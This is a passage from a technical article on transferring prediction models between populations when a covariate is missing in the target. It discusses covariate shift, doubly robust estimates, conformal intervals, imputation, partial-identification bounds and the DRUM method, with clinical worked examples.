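The combination also makes machine learning more usable here. Flexible methods converge slowly, and so does an estimate that depends on only one of them. The doubly robust estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which shrinks much faster than either, so standard confidence intervals can remain valid. Morrison and colleagues applied the method to a lung cancer model built on a US screening trial, using a nationally representative health survey for the covariates of people eligible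 for screening. The predictor may also use fewer covariates than the assumption does. For example, a clinic might want a risk score that needs only five questions, but evaluate it using the longer record that makes covariate shift plausible. That record must exist in the target, so it cannot include A.

A source may also lack some outcomes, as when a hospital learns whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address this by multiplying each observed loss by the importance weight, dividing it by the probability that a source patient with the same X has a recorded outcome, and then adding a doubly robust correction. In experiments on intensive care records, their estimate tracked the true error in the target more closely than methods that addressed only the shift in covariates or only the missing outcomes.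 They assume that X accounts for which patients have recorded outcomes. If doctors ordered tests partly because of A, dropping A from the start causes a bias that these weights do not remove.

### Prediction intervals

Weights can also give a range for each patient's outcome. Conformal prediction builds such ranges from a predictor's past errors. An analyst sets aside some source records, finds the number r that 90% of the absolute errors on those records do not exceed, and reports each prediction plus or minus r.

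Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital stay, and its absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days for younger patients and between 0 and 20 days for older ones. As before, 80% of source patients and 40% of target patients are younger. In the source, r is 10 days, because this covers all of the younger patients and half of the older ones, or 90% overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). In the target, the same interval covers only 70% of patients (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). If the analyst weights the source errors before finding r, it rises to about 16.7 days, and coverage in the target returns to 90%. That 90% is an average over the target population, in which the interval covers every younger patient but only 83% of older ones.

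Without any shift, conformal intervals reach their stated coverage in samples of any size. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* that this guarantee generally cannot be achieved when the analyst has to estimate the weights. The coverage of their intervals approaches the stated level as the sample grows, and they use corrections like those of Morrison and colleagues to make it do so faster.

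### Filling in A instead of dropping it

An analyst who already has a good model of Y given X and A may be reluctant to discard it, and may prefer to fill in A from what X suggests. Done properly, this changes nothing. Suppose the analyst takes the distribution of A among source patients with the same x and averages the full regression over it. The prediction is

Σₐ f(x,a) · P_S(A = a | X = x) = m_S(x)

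which is the averaging identity for the source. For our patients, it is 0.28, the same figure that a regression on X alone would give.

The two methods are therefore correct in the same cases. In the target where only 10% of these patients have A = 1, imputation also predicts 0.28, while the correct prediction is still 0.13. The imputed values depend only on the target's X and the source's relation between X and A, so imputation can improve the prediction only if information about A in the target comes from elsewhere.

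With finite samples the results may differ slightly, because the analyst has to fit two models instead of one. When both are linear regressions on the same source records, the results are identical, because substituting the fitted value of A into the full regression reproduces the coefficients of the short regression exactly. Imputation is still useful when a hospital has a published formula for f and an estimate of how A depends on X, but no access to the original records.

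Shortcuts such as drawing a single random value of A for each patient break the equivalence. The single draw gives predictions of 0.40 for 60% of our patients and 0.10 for the rest. In a target that resembles the source, this raises the mean squared error from 0.2016 to 0.2232, because the random variation in the predictions adds 0.0216. Averaging the predictions over ten draws reduces the added error to about 0.002.

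Filling in the mean of A removes the randomness but fails when f is not linear in a, as with f(x,a) = a². If A has a standard normal distribution at every x, the prediction is 0² = 0 for everyone, but the correct prediction is the average of A², which is 1. More data will not correct this error, because it remains even when the mean of A is known exactly.

### Missingness shift

Zhou and colleagues study missingness shift, in which populations have the same distribution of covariates and outcomes but differ in how these are recorded. Their motivating case is a regional health provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

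It matters a lot whether the records distinguish a missing value from a true zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an indicator marks each missing value, missingness shift is a case of covariate shift, with the indicators counted among the covariates. The proof requires values to be missing at random or with a probability that depends only on covariates that are always recorded. People with the same recorded values and the same covariates missing then have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and only the frequency of each combination changes.

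The indicator for a missing A is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target, so the two populations do not overlap on it. The source therefore has no data on how outcomes depend on X when the indicator is 1, and reweighting cannot supply any. The analyst can fill this gap by deleting A from every source record, which sets the indicator to 1. A regression on those records gives m_S. Zhou and colleagues assume that the covariates and outcomes have the same joint distribution everywhere, so m_S equals m_T. Covariate shift on X would be enough to justify the same step.

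The refitting is essential. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, keeping the source coefficients and setting the missing A to zero gave a mean squared error of 10, while refitting the regression without A gave 1.9.

The error of the unrefitted predictor grows with the direct effect of A on Y. Let Y = bA + cX + noise and X = −(b/c)A + noise, where A and each noise term have variance 1; the earlier example has b = 3 and c = 1. A's direct contribution to Y cancels its contribution through X, so the variance of Y is c² + 1, but the error of the unrefitted predictor is b² + 1. With c fixed at 1, raising b from 3 to 10 raises the error from 10 to 101, while the variance of Y remains 2.

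Another of their examples has two identical covariates. The source data almost always include the second and seldom the first, so the best linear predictor there relies almost entirely on the second. In the target data, the first is almost always included and the second seldom is. The source predictor therefore does no better in the target than predicting the mean for everyone, even though the first covariate is a perfect substitute for the second.

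Missingness shift can also affect the kept covariates. Suppose X includes vaccination status and the records do not distinguish "unvaccinated" from "unknown". The same entry then describes different groups of people in a hospital that asks every patient and one that does not, so covariate shift on X fails even if the two patient populations are identical. If entries are missing completely at random, the analyst can make the records comparable without knowing the true vaccination rate. For example, if 80% of source patients and 40% of target patients have a vaccination on file, deleting half of the source's recorded vaccinations at random and refitting gives the right predictor for the target. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a way to adjust the coefficients directly.

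### When past decisions depended on A

So far, dropping A has meant deleting it before training, which is a mistake if A influenced decisions that determined which outcomes the source records contain. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a child abuse hotline, where workers decide which calls to investigate partly from what the caller tells them. The agency keeps the content of the calls, but its software cannot process speech in time for the decision, so a risk score has to work without that content. In other cases, A is left out because the law forbids the use of a characteristic such as race, or because an institution wants a simpler model.

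Suppose doctors want to predict how our patients would do without a treatment. Of 1,000 source patients with the same X, 600 have A = 1 and 400 have A = 0. Without treatment, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would do well. Doctors left 150 of the first group and 300 of the second untreated. Of these 450, 60 + 30 = 90 did well, so a regression on X in the untreated group predicts 20%. The correct figure for all 1,000 is 28%.

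The error of 8 points has the same form as the gap between populations. One third of the untreated patients have A = 1, compared with 60% of all patients, and 0.30 × (1/3 − 0.6) = −0.08. But the analyst can correct this error, because the source records A for everyone. Coston and colleagues first regress Y on X and A among the untreated, which gives 0.40 for A = 1 and 0.10 for A = 0. They then apply this regression to all source patients, treated or not, and regress the fitted values on X. The resulting predictor uses only X and gives 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. Their preferred version adds a doubly robust correction based on each patient's probability of going untreated.

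The repair works only if X and A together account for the link between past decisions and outcomes, and if some patients with each combination of X and A went untreated. Imputing A when the model is in use does not help because, as Coston and colleagues note, the imputed value is a function of X and so adds no information beyond X.

Coston and colleagues assume that the people in the training data and the people who later receive predictions come from one population. Barnatchez and colleagues allow the distribution of X to differ between the two groups, and assume covariate shift on X for the outcome that each decision would produce. In their simulations, 5, 10 or 15 covariates were missing from the target. Intervals that ignored these covariates' role in past decisions covered more than the intended 90% of outcomes under one way of scoring prediction errors and less under another, and the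 bias grew with the number of missing covariates. Intervals that used the missing covariates in training covered about 90%. Results were similar on data modelled on an education trial. The simulated populations satisfy covariate shift on X by design, so these results support using the missing covariates in training but provide no evidence that the assumption holds in practice.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, extend the problem to sequences of decisions, where an early choice affects the patient's later condition. They also estimate how much using the missing covariate A would improve the results of those decisions. They learn two decision rules on half of the historical data, one that uses A and one that does not, and compare the results each would achieve on the other half. If the difference exceeds the cost of recording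 A, an institution has reason to start recording it. The comparison describes the historical population, so the benefit may be larger or smaller in a target population where A has a different distribution.

### If the distribution of A given X differs

The main objection to this assumption is that people with the same X may have a different distribution of A in the target. If they do, and conditional stability holds, covariate shift on X fails unless A is irrelevant to the outcome or the changes happen to cancel. None of the methods above would reveal this failure. In the target where only 10% of our patients have A = 1, the regression, the imputed prediction and the reweighted fit all give 0.28 for a group whose true rate is 0.13. Larger samples would make the analyst more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

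The estimated error can also mislead, sometimes by being too high. For a prediction of 0.28, the source data suggest a mean squared error of 0.2016 in this group. The true error in the target is 0.1356, because good outcomes are rarer there, which lowers the squared error of this prediction. A hospital that later measured only the overall error would find it lower than estimated, even though the model predicted more than twice each patient's true chance of a good outcome.

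Before outcomes arrive, Ulichney and Coston acknowledge, the available data cannot directly test covariate shift. What an analyst can do is ask how much the conclusions would change if it failed. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this by tilting the source's distribution of Y given X:

P_T(y | x) is proportional to e^(η·q(y)) · P_S(y | x)

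Here q is an increasing function that the analyst chooses, and η measures the departure from covariate shift. When η is 0, the assumption holds. When η is positive, higher outcomes are more common in the target than in the source among people with the same X. For a yes-or-no outcome with q(y) = y, the tilt multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^η:

m_T(x) / (1 − m_T(x)) = e^η · m_S(x) / (1 − m_S(x))

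An η of about −0.96 multiplies the odds by 0.38, which lowers our patients' probability from 0.28 to 0.13. For any η, the analyst can recalculate both the predictions and the expected error in the target. At −0.96, the expected error of predicting 0.28 is 0.13 × 0.72² + 0.87 × 0.28² = 0.1356, which is the correct value. The method requires no model of A, and it also works when something other than A causes the same change in the distribution of Y given X.

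The data available before outcomes are known cannot determine η, so its range has to come from outside knowledge. Few people have intuitions about a tilt parameter, but many could estimate the share of target patients likely to have the outcome. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh therefore look for the η at which the tilted predictions, averaged over the target's sample of X, equal a plausible outcome rate. Published totals might supply that rate even when individual outcomes are unavailable.

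They illustrate this with a study of heart surgery. The source is 430 patients who declined to join a randomised trial but had surgery, and the target is the trial's surgery patients. The outcome is death within ten years, which occurred in 18.6% of the source. If the rate in the target is between half and twice that figure (9.3% to 37.2%), η ranges from −0.95 to 1.25. Over this range, the estimated mean squared error of the prediction model rises from 0.11 to 0.27.

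That is a wide range. If 37.2% of the target patients died, assigning everyone a risk of 37.2% would give an error of 0.23, so at the pessimistic end the model is worse than using no covariates. At the optimistic end it may be quite useful. The width comes almost entirely from the assumed death rates, so an analyst would learn more by narrowing the range of those rates than by collecting more source records.

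Using a single η also assumes that the odds change by the same factor for every patient. A change in local practice might instead alter A only among older patients, or in opposite directions for different groups. Matching the overall outcome rate would not detect this. The analyst could let η vary with X, but would then need outside knowledge about each group.

The tilt also doesn't use what the source shows about A. In our example, an η of −2 would imply a rate of about 5%, but no mixture of patients with chances of 10% and 40% can have a rate below 10%. If conditional stability holds, we can therefore rule out values of η below about −1.25 or above 0.54 for this group without guessing the outcome rate in the target.

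## Assuming only the outcome given all covariates is stable

An analyst who doubts that A has the same distribution given X in both populations can assume only conditional stability. The full regression f(x,a) still carries over from the source, but this assumption doesn't restrict how common each value of A is in the target. The data therefore usually no longer determine a single value for m_T(x).

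This assumption is most attractive when A describes something that directly affects the outcome. A cardiac arrest patient in Seoul and one in Seattle with the same heart rhythm, blood pH and other characteristics may have much the same chance of recovery, even if ambulances arrive at different speeds in the two cities and so find patients in different states. Li and colleagues argue similarly that the relation between a patient's condition on presentation and the neurological outcome is plausibly stable. The short regression mixes that relation with local conditions, because it averages over the values of A that happened to be common in the source.

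In the American registry, the missing covariates A matter to the prediction, and the kept covariates X are a poor substitute for them. Adding A to the model raises by about 7 percentage points the probability that it ranks a random patient with a good outcome above a random patient with a poor one. Linear regressions on X explain, on average, only 3.5% of the variation in A.

Leaving the distribution of A open is also more honest. An analyst who wrongly assumes covariate shift on X gets a precise but false figure, such as 28% for patients whose true chance is 13%. Assuming only conditional stability gives a range that reflects the analyst's ignorance about A, and a hospital can decide whether narrowing it is worth the effort.

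The range may not hold if f itself changes. Suppose worse hospital care halved both chances of a good outcome in our example, to 20% with A = 1 and 5% with A = 0. If 20% of the target patients had A = 1, 8% would do well, which is lower than any mixture of the source's 40% and 10%.

### The range that remains

The short regression in the target is an average of f(x,a), with weights that are unknown but cannot be negative and must add up to 1. An average cannot lie outside the values it averages, so

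minₐ f(x,a) ≤ m_T(x) ≤ maxₐ f(x,a)

For our patients, let q be the share of the target group with A = 1. Then

m_T(x) = 0.10 + 0.30q

and m_T(x) lies between 0.10, if nobody has A = 1, and 0.40, if everybody does. Each value in between corresponds to some q, so the data and the assumption cannot rule any of them out. Econometricians call such bounds sharp. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

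The range is wider the more A matters, so the approach is least informative when A was most useful in the source. Dropping A is also most dangerous in that case.

Even this range requires overlap in A. Suppose that up to 10% of the target patients have a value of A that never occurs in the source, such as a result from a new kind of test. The source has no data on their outcomes, so their chance of doing well could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower limit for the whole group then falls to 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, and the upper limit rises to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. The analyst could not detect this problem from the target data, which do not include A.

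The endpoints are harder to estimate when A is continuous. The lowest and highest values of f may occur at extreme blood pH levels that only a handful of source patients had, and the extremes of an estimated curve tend to be where the estimate is most wrong. When A includes several variables, the lower endpoint describes a population in which every patient has the combination of values that gives the lowest f. Few people would find such a population plausible, so the unrestricted range is mainly useful as a starting point.

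Cross and Manski studied the reverse problem. They asked how the 1996 US presidential election would have turned out in a population with a different demographic make-up, all else equal. Researchers asking such questions know each district's make-up and vote totals, but not how each demographic group voted. Here the analyst knows f, the equivalent of how each group voted, but not the make-up of the target population. Cross and Manski derived sharp bounds on the long regression, which they could calculate exactly for outcomes with a finite number of values. Molinari and Peski (2006), in *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"*, extended the calculation to other outcomes.

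Their problem shows why full source records are useful. If an analyst knew only that 28% of our source patients did well and that 60% had A = 1, many pairs of values for f(x,1) and f(x,0) would be possible. Even if a survey found A = 1 in 10% of the target group, m_T(x) could be anything from about 0.05 to 0.63. With full source records, the same survey would give m_T(x) = 0.13.

### Narrowing the range with outside knowledge

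Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to believe. Manski proposes a compromise he calls bounded variation, in which a clinician places limits on an unknown quantity instead of guessing its value. He applied this to the risk of breast cancer among heavy drinkers and the life expectancy of people with high blood pressure. In both cases, the bounds were wide without such limits and considerably narrower with limits he considered credible.

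The same idea works for the distribution of A. Suppose that clinicians who know both populations are confident that the share with A = 1 in the target is within 20 percentage points of the source's 60%. It then lies between 40% and 80%, and m_T(x) lies between

0.10 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.22 and 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.34

This removes more than half of the original range. If a survey established that the share was 50%, the range would shrink to one number, 0.25.

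Limits are easier to defend than a single guess. Manski recounts many psychological studies which found that clinicians' judgements of risk are usually no better than a statistical formula, even when the clinicians know things about the patient that the formula leaves out. An expert's best guess at the whole distribution of blood pH in another country deserves similar caution. It is easier for the expert to say which average levels would be surprising.

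Even when the target dataset lacks A, a neighbouring hospital may record it, or staff may be able to look it up for a few hundred patients. In the cardiac arrest study, some of the Asian sites recorded ambulance response time, but Li and colleagues treated it as missing everywhere because their method required the same covariates to be missing in every target population. An analyst could have used those records to limit the plausible distribution of response times and so narrow the range, although they would have given no direct information about epinephrine dose or blood pH.

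The information should concern A among people with the same X. Suppose we know only that 40% of all target patients have A = 1 and that our group makes up half of the target. The share with A = 1 in our group could be anything from 0% to 80%, because the patients with A = 1 could all be in the other half or all be in our group. So m_T(x) could be anything from 0.10 to 0.34. The average outcome across the whole target may be much easier to determine than the prediction for any one group. If A = 1 raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points in every group, that average depends on A only through the overall share of target patients with A = 1.

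### The parallel method for treatment effects

Researchers who apply the results of clinical trials to wider populations have developed this approach furthest. They want to know the average effect of a treatment in the target population. The covariate that the trial records but the target dataset lacks is an effect modifier, meaning a characteristic that changes how well the treatment works.

Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator...*, start from a linear model. If X and A are both effect modifiers, the average effect in the target is

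b₀ + b₁ · E_T[X] + b₂ · E_T[A]

The three coefficients come from the trial and the mean of X from the target sample. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the mean of A, calculates the effect at each end, and reports the resulting range of effects.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this to a trial of counselling and nicotine patches for smokers who were attending drug or alcohol treatment programmes. The target was the wider US population of heavy smokers who had ever sought such treatment, represented by 934 people in a national survey. In the trial, the treatment cut smoking by about ten cigarettes a day on average, but the reduction was 2.37 cigarettes smaller for each additional point on a five-point scale of cigarette addiction. Trial participants averaged 4.05 on that scale. The survey did not include it, so they let the target's average vary from 3 to 5.

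If the missing covariate averages 3 in the target population, the estimated reduction is 9.87 cigarettes a day, and if it averages 5, the estimate is 5.13. The 95% confidence intervals at both ends exclude zero, so the conclusion that the treatment reduces smoking holds despite the missing covariate, although the size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of almost two. The upper end of the range is very cautious, because an average of 5, the maximum score, would require every smoker in the target population to score 5.

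In a second version, they first weighted the trial participants to resemble the target in race, sex, age and cigarettes smoked per day. The range became 8.36 to 4.83. In their simulations, weighting worked better when the model misrepresented the role of a modifier that both datasets record, because weighting fits the model mainly to the kinds of people found in the target.

*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) makes the assumptions explicit, including that the trial covers the target's whole range of each effect modifier. An analyst can check this for the modifiers that the target records, but not for the missing one. The 2018 paper also corrects the 2016 paper, which had extended the method to modifiers that even the trial did not record. The extension fails because omitting such a modifier generally distorts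 the other coefficients, so this approach needs a source that records every modifier.

Nguyen and colleagues' illustration concerns an HIV drug regimen and uses synthetic data modelled on a real trial. The outcome is a patient's count of CD4 cells, which the immune system needs to fight infection, and the missing covariate is severe immune suppression. They vary the share of target patients with this condition from 20% to 60%. Over that range, the estimated gain in CD4 count from the new regimen rises from 36.2 to 39.3, or falls from 38.4 to 37.5 if they weight the trial first. The confidence intervals run from about 26 to 51, so sampling error adds far more uncertainty here than the missing covariate does.

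They assumed that severe immune suppression was equally common among white and non-white people in the target population, so that they had only one number to vary. This assumption concerns the distribution of A given X, and it matters more for individual predictions than for an average effect. If suppression were more common than assumed in one group and less common in the other, the errors might cancel in the average, but the predictions for both groups would be wrong.

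*Causal effect on a target population* takes account of what X reveals about A. It assumes that the covariates follow a normal distribution with different means in the two populations but the same variances and correlations. With one kept and one missing covariate, an estimate that adjusts only for X then misses the true average effect by

c · [(E_T[A] − E_S[A]) − s · (E_T[X] − E_S[X])]

where c is the change in the treatment effect per unit of A, and s is the slope of A on X. Suppose that people in the target are 8 years older on average, and that a missing score rises by 0.05 per year of age. Age alone then accounts for a rise of 0.4 in the average score. If the average is really 0.6 higher, only the remaining 0.2 causes bias, and with c = 3 the estimate is off by 0.6 instead of 1.8.

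The paper also proves that filling in A by a linear regression on X doesn't reduce this bias, just as imputation from X doesn't improve predictions.

If the variances and correlations are equal in the two populations, the mean of A among people with the same X differs between the populations by the same amount, d, at every x. If f is also linear in a with a constant coefficient c, then m_T(x) = m_S(x) + c · d for everyone, so the analyst has only d to vary. But according to the paper, the analysis can be invalid if the correlations differ between the populations. A statistical test can compare the correlations among the kept covariates, but not those that involve A.

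### DRUM: one prediction from a range of possibilities

A range can be awkward to use. For example, software that sends an alert when a patient's risk passes a threshold needs one number per patient. Li and colleagues' method, DRUM, produces a single number by choosing the predictor that does best in the worst case. The name is short for "distributionally robust unsupervised transfer learning with structurally missing covariates".

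#### The objective

DRUM considers a set of possible distributions of A given X, written C(δ), and solves

max over m, min over P(A | X) in C(δ), of E[Y² − (Y − m(X))²]

In the expectation, X follows its distribution in the target, A follows the candidate distribution, and Y follows the source's distribution given X and A. Conditional stability justifies using the source's distribution of Y given X and A in the target.

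The difference Y² − (Y − m(X))² is how much the predictor m reduces squared error compared with predicting zero for everyone. For each predictor, DRUM finds the distribution of A that makes this reduction smallest. It then picks the predictor whose smallest reduction is largest.

Expanding the square gives 2Y · m(X) − m(X)². For our patients, if the candidate distribution implies a chance p of a good outcome and the prediction is m, the expected improvement is

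2pm − m²

A prediction of 0.28 improves on zero by 0.0784 if p is 0.28. If p is 0.10, the improvement is 0.056 − 0.0784 = −0.0224, so predicting zero is better. For any positive prediction m, the worst case is the lowest p that the set allows. If the set allows every distribution of A, the lowest p is 0.10, and the worst-case improvement is 0.2m − m², which is largest at m = 0.10.

#### The dual form

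Searching over all predictors and all distributions at once is hard. Li and colleagues simplify the problem by reversing the order of the two searches, to get what they call the dual form. A standard theorem allows this because the improvement is concave in the prediction and linear in the distribution of A, and the set of distributions is convex.

After the reversal, the distribution of A comes first and the predictor responds to it. For a fixed distribution, the best prediction at each x is the average of f(x,a) over that distribution, as the averaging identity implies. Substituting p for m in 2pm − m² leaves p², so the remaining problem is to minimise

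E_T[(average of f(X,A) over the candidate distribution of A given X)²]

The distribution that minimises this is the worst case, and DRUM's predictor is the average of f over it. In our example, p² is smallest when p is 0.10, which agrees with the direct calculation. More generally, DRUM finds the plausible distribution of A that brings the predictions as close to zero as possible, and then predicts as if that distribution were the true one.

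#### The limit on the distribution of A

With no limit on the distribution of A, DRUM would always assume the most extreme case. C(δ) therefore contains only distributions that are close enough to the source's. Li and colleagues measure closeness by the energy distance. If A and A′ are independent draws from one distribution, and B and B′ are independent draws from another, it is

2E‖A − B‖ − E‖A − A′‖ − E‖B − B′‖

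The first term measures the distance between draws from different distributions, and the other two subtract the distance between draws from the same distribution. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. Comparing means alone would miss changes in spread or shape, which matter when f is nonlinear in a.

For a yes-or-no A, the energy distance is twice the squared difference between the two shares. With 60% in the source, we can work out by hand what each radius δ allows if our patients are the only group:

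| Radius δ | Target shares with A = 1 that the radius allows | DRUM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 50% to 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 40% to 80% | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 10% to 100% | 0.13 |
| 0.72 | 0% to 100% | 0.10 |

A radius of zero gives the source's short regression, so DRUM includes the previous approach as a special case. A radius of 0.08 expresses the clinicians' belief that the share is between 40% and 80%. The analyst would need a radius of at least 0.50 to allow for the target in which only 10% have A = 1, and could not learn this from the source records or the target's sample of X.

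In the cardiac arrest study, Li and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and chose 0.3 because, combined with the other settings, it gave the best predictions on a small set of Singapore patients with known outcomes. This radius is hard to interpret. In training they measure distance as half the energy distance, so for a single standardized, normally distributed covariate, a radius of 0.3 would allow the mean to move by about one standard deviation. Their A has three variables, which share the radius.

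People with different X also share the limit. It applies to the energy distance averaged over the source's distribution of X, but the objective averages over the target's. Suppose younger and older patients have the same f and the same distribution of A in the source, so m_S is 0.28 for both. As in the earlier example, older patients make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. With a radius of 0.02, the worst case changes the distribution of A much more among older patients, because they count for more in the objective and less towards the limit. The minimisation gives predictions of about 0.27 for younger patients and 0.22 for older ones, although the source data show no difference between them.

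This might be reasonable if older patients were more likely to differ between the populations. But DRUM's objective uses no evidence that they are, and the difference comes only from the age mix. An analyst with separate knowledge about each group could set separate limits.

#### The generator and the plug-in predictor

When A is continuous, there are infinitely many distributions to search. Li and colleagues represent them with a generator, which is a neural network that takes a patient's x and some random noise and returns a possible value of A. Feeding it the same x with fresh noise each time produces a sample from a distribution of A given x, and changing the network's parameters changes that distribution. The procedure has three stages:

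1. Train a neural network on the source records to estimate the full regression.
2. Train the generator to imitate the source's distribution of A given X. Then adjust it to make the mean squared prediction in the target as small as possible, with a penalty that grows for as long as the generator remains outside the radius.
3. For each new patient, draw many values of A from the adjusted generator and average the estimated full regression over them.

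In symbols, the plug-in predictor is

m̂(x) = (1/L) Σₗ f̂(x, g(x, εₗ))

where f̂ is the estimated full regression, g is the generator, and ε₁ to ε_L are the draws of noise. The result is a function of x alone, so a hospital can use it without recording A.

The main practical weakness of the plug-in predictor is its reliance on f̂. Li and colleagues point out that the search for a worst case steers the generator towards values of A where f̂ gives extreme predictions, and f̂ may be wrong there. They add a bias correction to reduce this problem. The current generator also requires A to be continuous, so it would need modification to handle our yes-or-no example, although the objective applies to both kinds of covariate.

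### What "robust" means depends on the criterion

DRUM's worst case is the one in which the predictor improves least on predicting zero. Other definitions give different predictions from the same information. The comparison below, which does not come from Li and colleagues, applies three criteria to our example. The chance p can be anything from 0.10 to 0.40, with no limit on the radius.

Manski considers minimax regret for medical decisions. Regret is how much worse a prediction does than the best one that someone who knew p could have made. Under squared error, predicting m has regret (m − p)². Predicting 0.25, the midpoint of the range, minimizes the largest possible regret, which is then 0.15² = 0.0225.

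Minimax squared error looks at the total error instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)²

The first term is the error that remains even if the prediction equals p, and it is largest when p is 0.5. In our range, the outcome is hardest to predict when p is 0.40, and applying the criterion means predicting 0.40 to guard against that case.

| Prediction | Smallest improvement on predicting zero | Largest regret | Largest squared error |
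|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (DRUM) | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.3300 |
| 0.25 (minimax regret) | −0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.2625 |
| 0.28 (source's short regression) | −0.0224 | 0.0324 | 0.2544 |
| 0.40 (minimax squared error) | −0.0800 | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |

Each method does best by its own standard. The source's prediction of 0.28 is never the best, but its largest regret is smaller than that of DRUM's prediction or the minimax squared error prediction. Calling a predictor robust therefore means little without saying what it is robust against.

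DRUM's prediction also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose that Y = 1 stands for a bad outcome rather than a good one. The chance of a bad outcome lies between 0.60 and 0.90, and DRUM predicts the value closest to zero, 0.60. This implies a 0.40 chance of a good outcome, whereas DRUM predicted 0.10 for the same patients under the original coding. Limiting the radius reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. With a radius of 0.08, reversing the coding moves the predicted chance of a good outcome from 0.22 to 0.34. The other two criteria give the same answer under either coding.

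This happens because the objective measures improvement over a prediction of zero. If it measured improvement over some other fixed prediction r, the same algebra would give the value in the range closest to r. That value is 0.10 for r = 0 and 0.40 for r = 1, and recoding has the same effect as setting r = 1. Minimax squared error is the case r = 0.5. If r were the source's own prediction, 0.28, the method would return 0.28 for any radius, because the set always includes the source's distribution of A.

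Li and colleagues describe the zero reference as a deliberate choice. It measures a predictor's usefulness against making no prediction, so the method favours predictors whose benefit persists under unfavourable distributions of A. This makes sense when zero represents an absence of information, as it might for a continuous outcome measured from its average. But for a yes-or-no outcome, predicting zero means predicting with certainty that the event will not happen. In the cardiac arrest study, 1 represented a good outcome, and good outcomes were much rarer in Asia than in the United States, so pulling predictions towards zero moved them in the right direction.

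An analyst might still prefer DRUM's low prediction if overestimating a patient's chances would do more harm than underestimating them. But it would be clearer to build that preference into the decision, as Manski does. He treats risk assessment as a step towards choosing a treatment and asks whether the available range is enough to settle the choice.

Suppose that the net benefit of transferring one of our patients to a specialist centre is the chance of a good outcome there minus 0.20, so a transfer is worthwhile if that chance is above 20%. If the chance is between 0.10 and 0.40, the net benefit is between −0.10 and 0.20. A doctor who wants the best worst case would not transfer the patient, because that avoids any loss. A doctor who wants to minimise the largest regret would, because a needless transfer loses at most 0.10, while a missed one forgoes up to 0.20. If outside knowledge narrows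 the range to between 0.22 and 0.34, both doctors would transfer the patient without needing to know exactly how common A is.

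## Assuming that some other relation is stable

Conditional stability and covariate shift on X are both assumptions about the distribution of Y given covariates, and both generally fail if a disease becomes rarer for reasons that no covariate captures. Another relation may still stay the same, as in the earlier example, where the disease became rarer in this way but the test for it worked as before.

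### The distribution of A given X and Y

Several recent papers on missing covariates build on this kind of stability. They assume that people with the same X and the same outcome have the same distribution of A in both populations:

P_T(A | X, Y) = P_S(A | X, Y)

Zhao and Wang call this assumption sub-population shift. It allows the joint distribution of X and Y to differ between the populations in any way. It is weaker than label shift, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of all the covariates in both populations, including the same age distribution among the sick.

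The assumption is most natural when A is a consequence of Y and the population has no other influence on A:

population → Y → A, with X affecting both Y and A

It also holds if the populations differ only because a study selected people by outcome, regardless of their covariates, for example by recruiting equal numbers of patients with and without a disease.

The assumption is harder to defend when A causes Y. Suppose that people in the target are heavier because food is cheaper there. They need less of a genetic tendency to reach a given weight, so among people of the same weight, those in the target will have lower genetic risk scores on average. Zhao and Wang's main example uses genetic scores and body mass index, and they advise caution when ancestry, recruitment or study site affects A in ways that X and Y do not capture.

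#### What it identifies

Without target outcomes, the assumption does not constrain m_T. The disease rate in our group could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas conditional stability limited it to between 0.10 and 0.40. With target outcomes, the analyst can estimate m_T directly, and the assumption adds the full regression in the target. That regression matters to a researcher studying how A relates to Y there, or to a hospital about to introduce the test.

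Of 1,000 patients in the source, 280 have the disease, and 240 of those test positive. Of the 720 without the disease, 360 test positive. Suppose the target's records show that only 130 in 1,000 have the disease. We weight each source patient with the disease by 130/280, or 0.46, and each of the others by 870/720, or 1.21. The weighted source has about 111 positive tests among patients with the disease and 435 among the rest. The risk of disease is therefore 111/546, or 20%, after a positive test and 4% after a negative one. The coefficient of A in a linear regression is the difference between these risks, which is 0.16 in the target, compared with 0.30 in the source.

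Imputation gives the same figures from the target records. The analyst treats 86% of the 130 patients with the disease (111) and 50% of the other 870 (435) as positive.

#### Combining weights and imputation

With many covariates, both methods need models. The weight is now the joint density of X and Y in the target divided by their joint density in the source, which the analyst can estimate because both populations record X and Y. Imputation is more complicated. To fit a linear regression with coefficients β for A and θ for X, the analyst sets several averages to zero, including the average of

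A · (Y − βA − θX)

Multiplying this out produces A², so the analyst has to model the means of both A and A² given X and Y. One model is enough for a yes-or-no covariate such as smoking, because A² then equals A. Zhao and Wang use this shortcut in *Doubly Robust Transfer Learning Under Sub-group Shift for Cohort-Level Missing Indicator Covariates*. Logistic regression involves a nonlinear function of A that also depends on the unknown coefficients, so Zhao and Deng (2026) model the whole distribution of A given X and Y in *Doubly robust target inference for generalized linear regression with completely missing covariates*.

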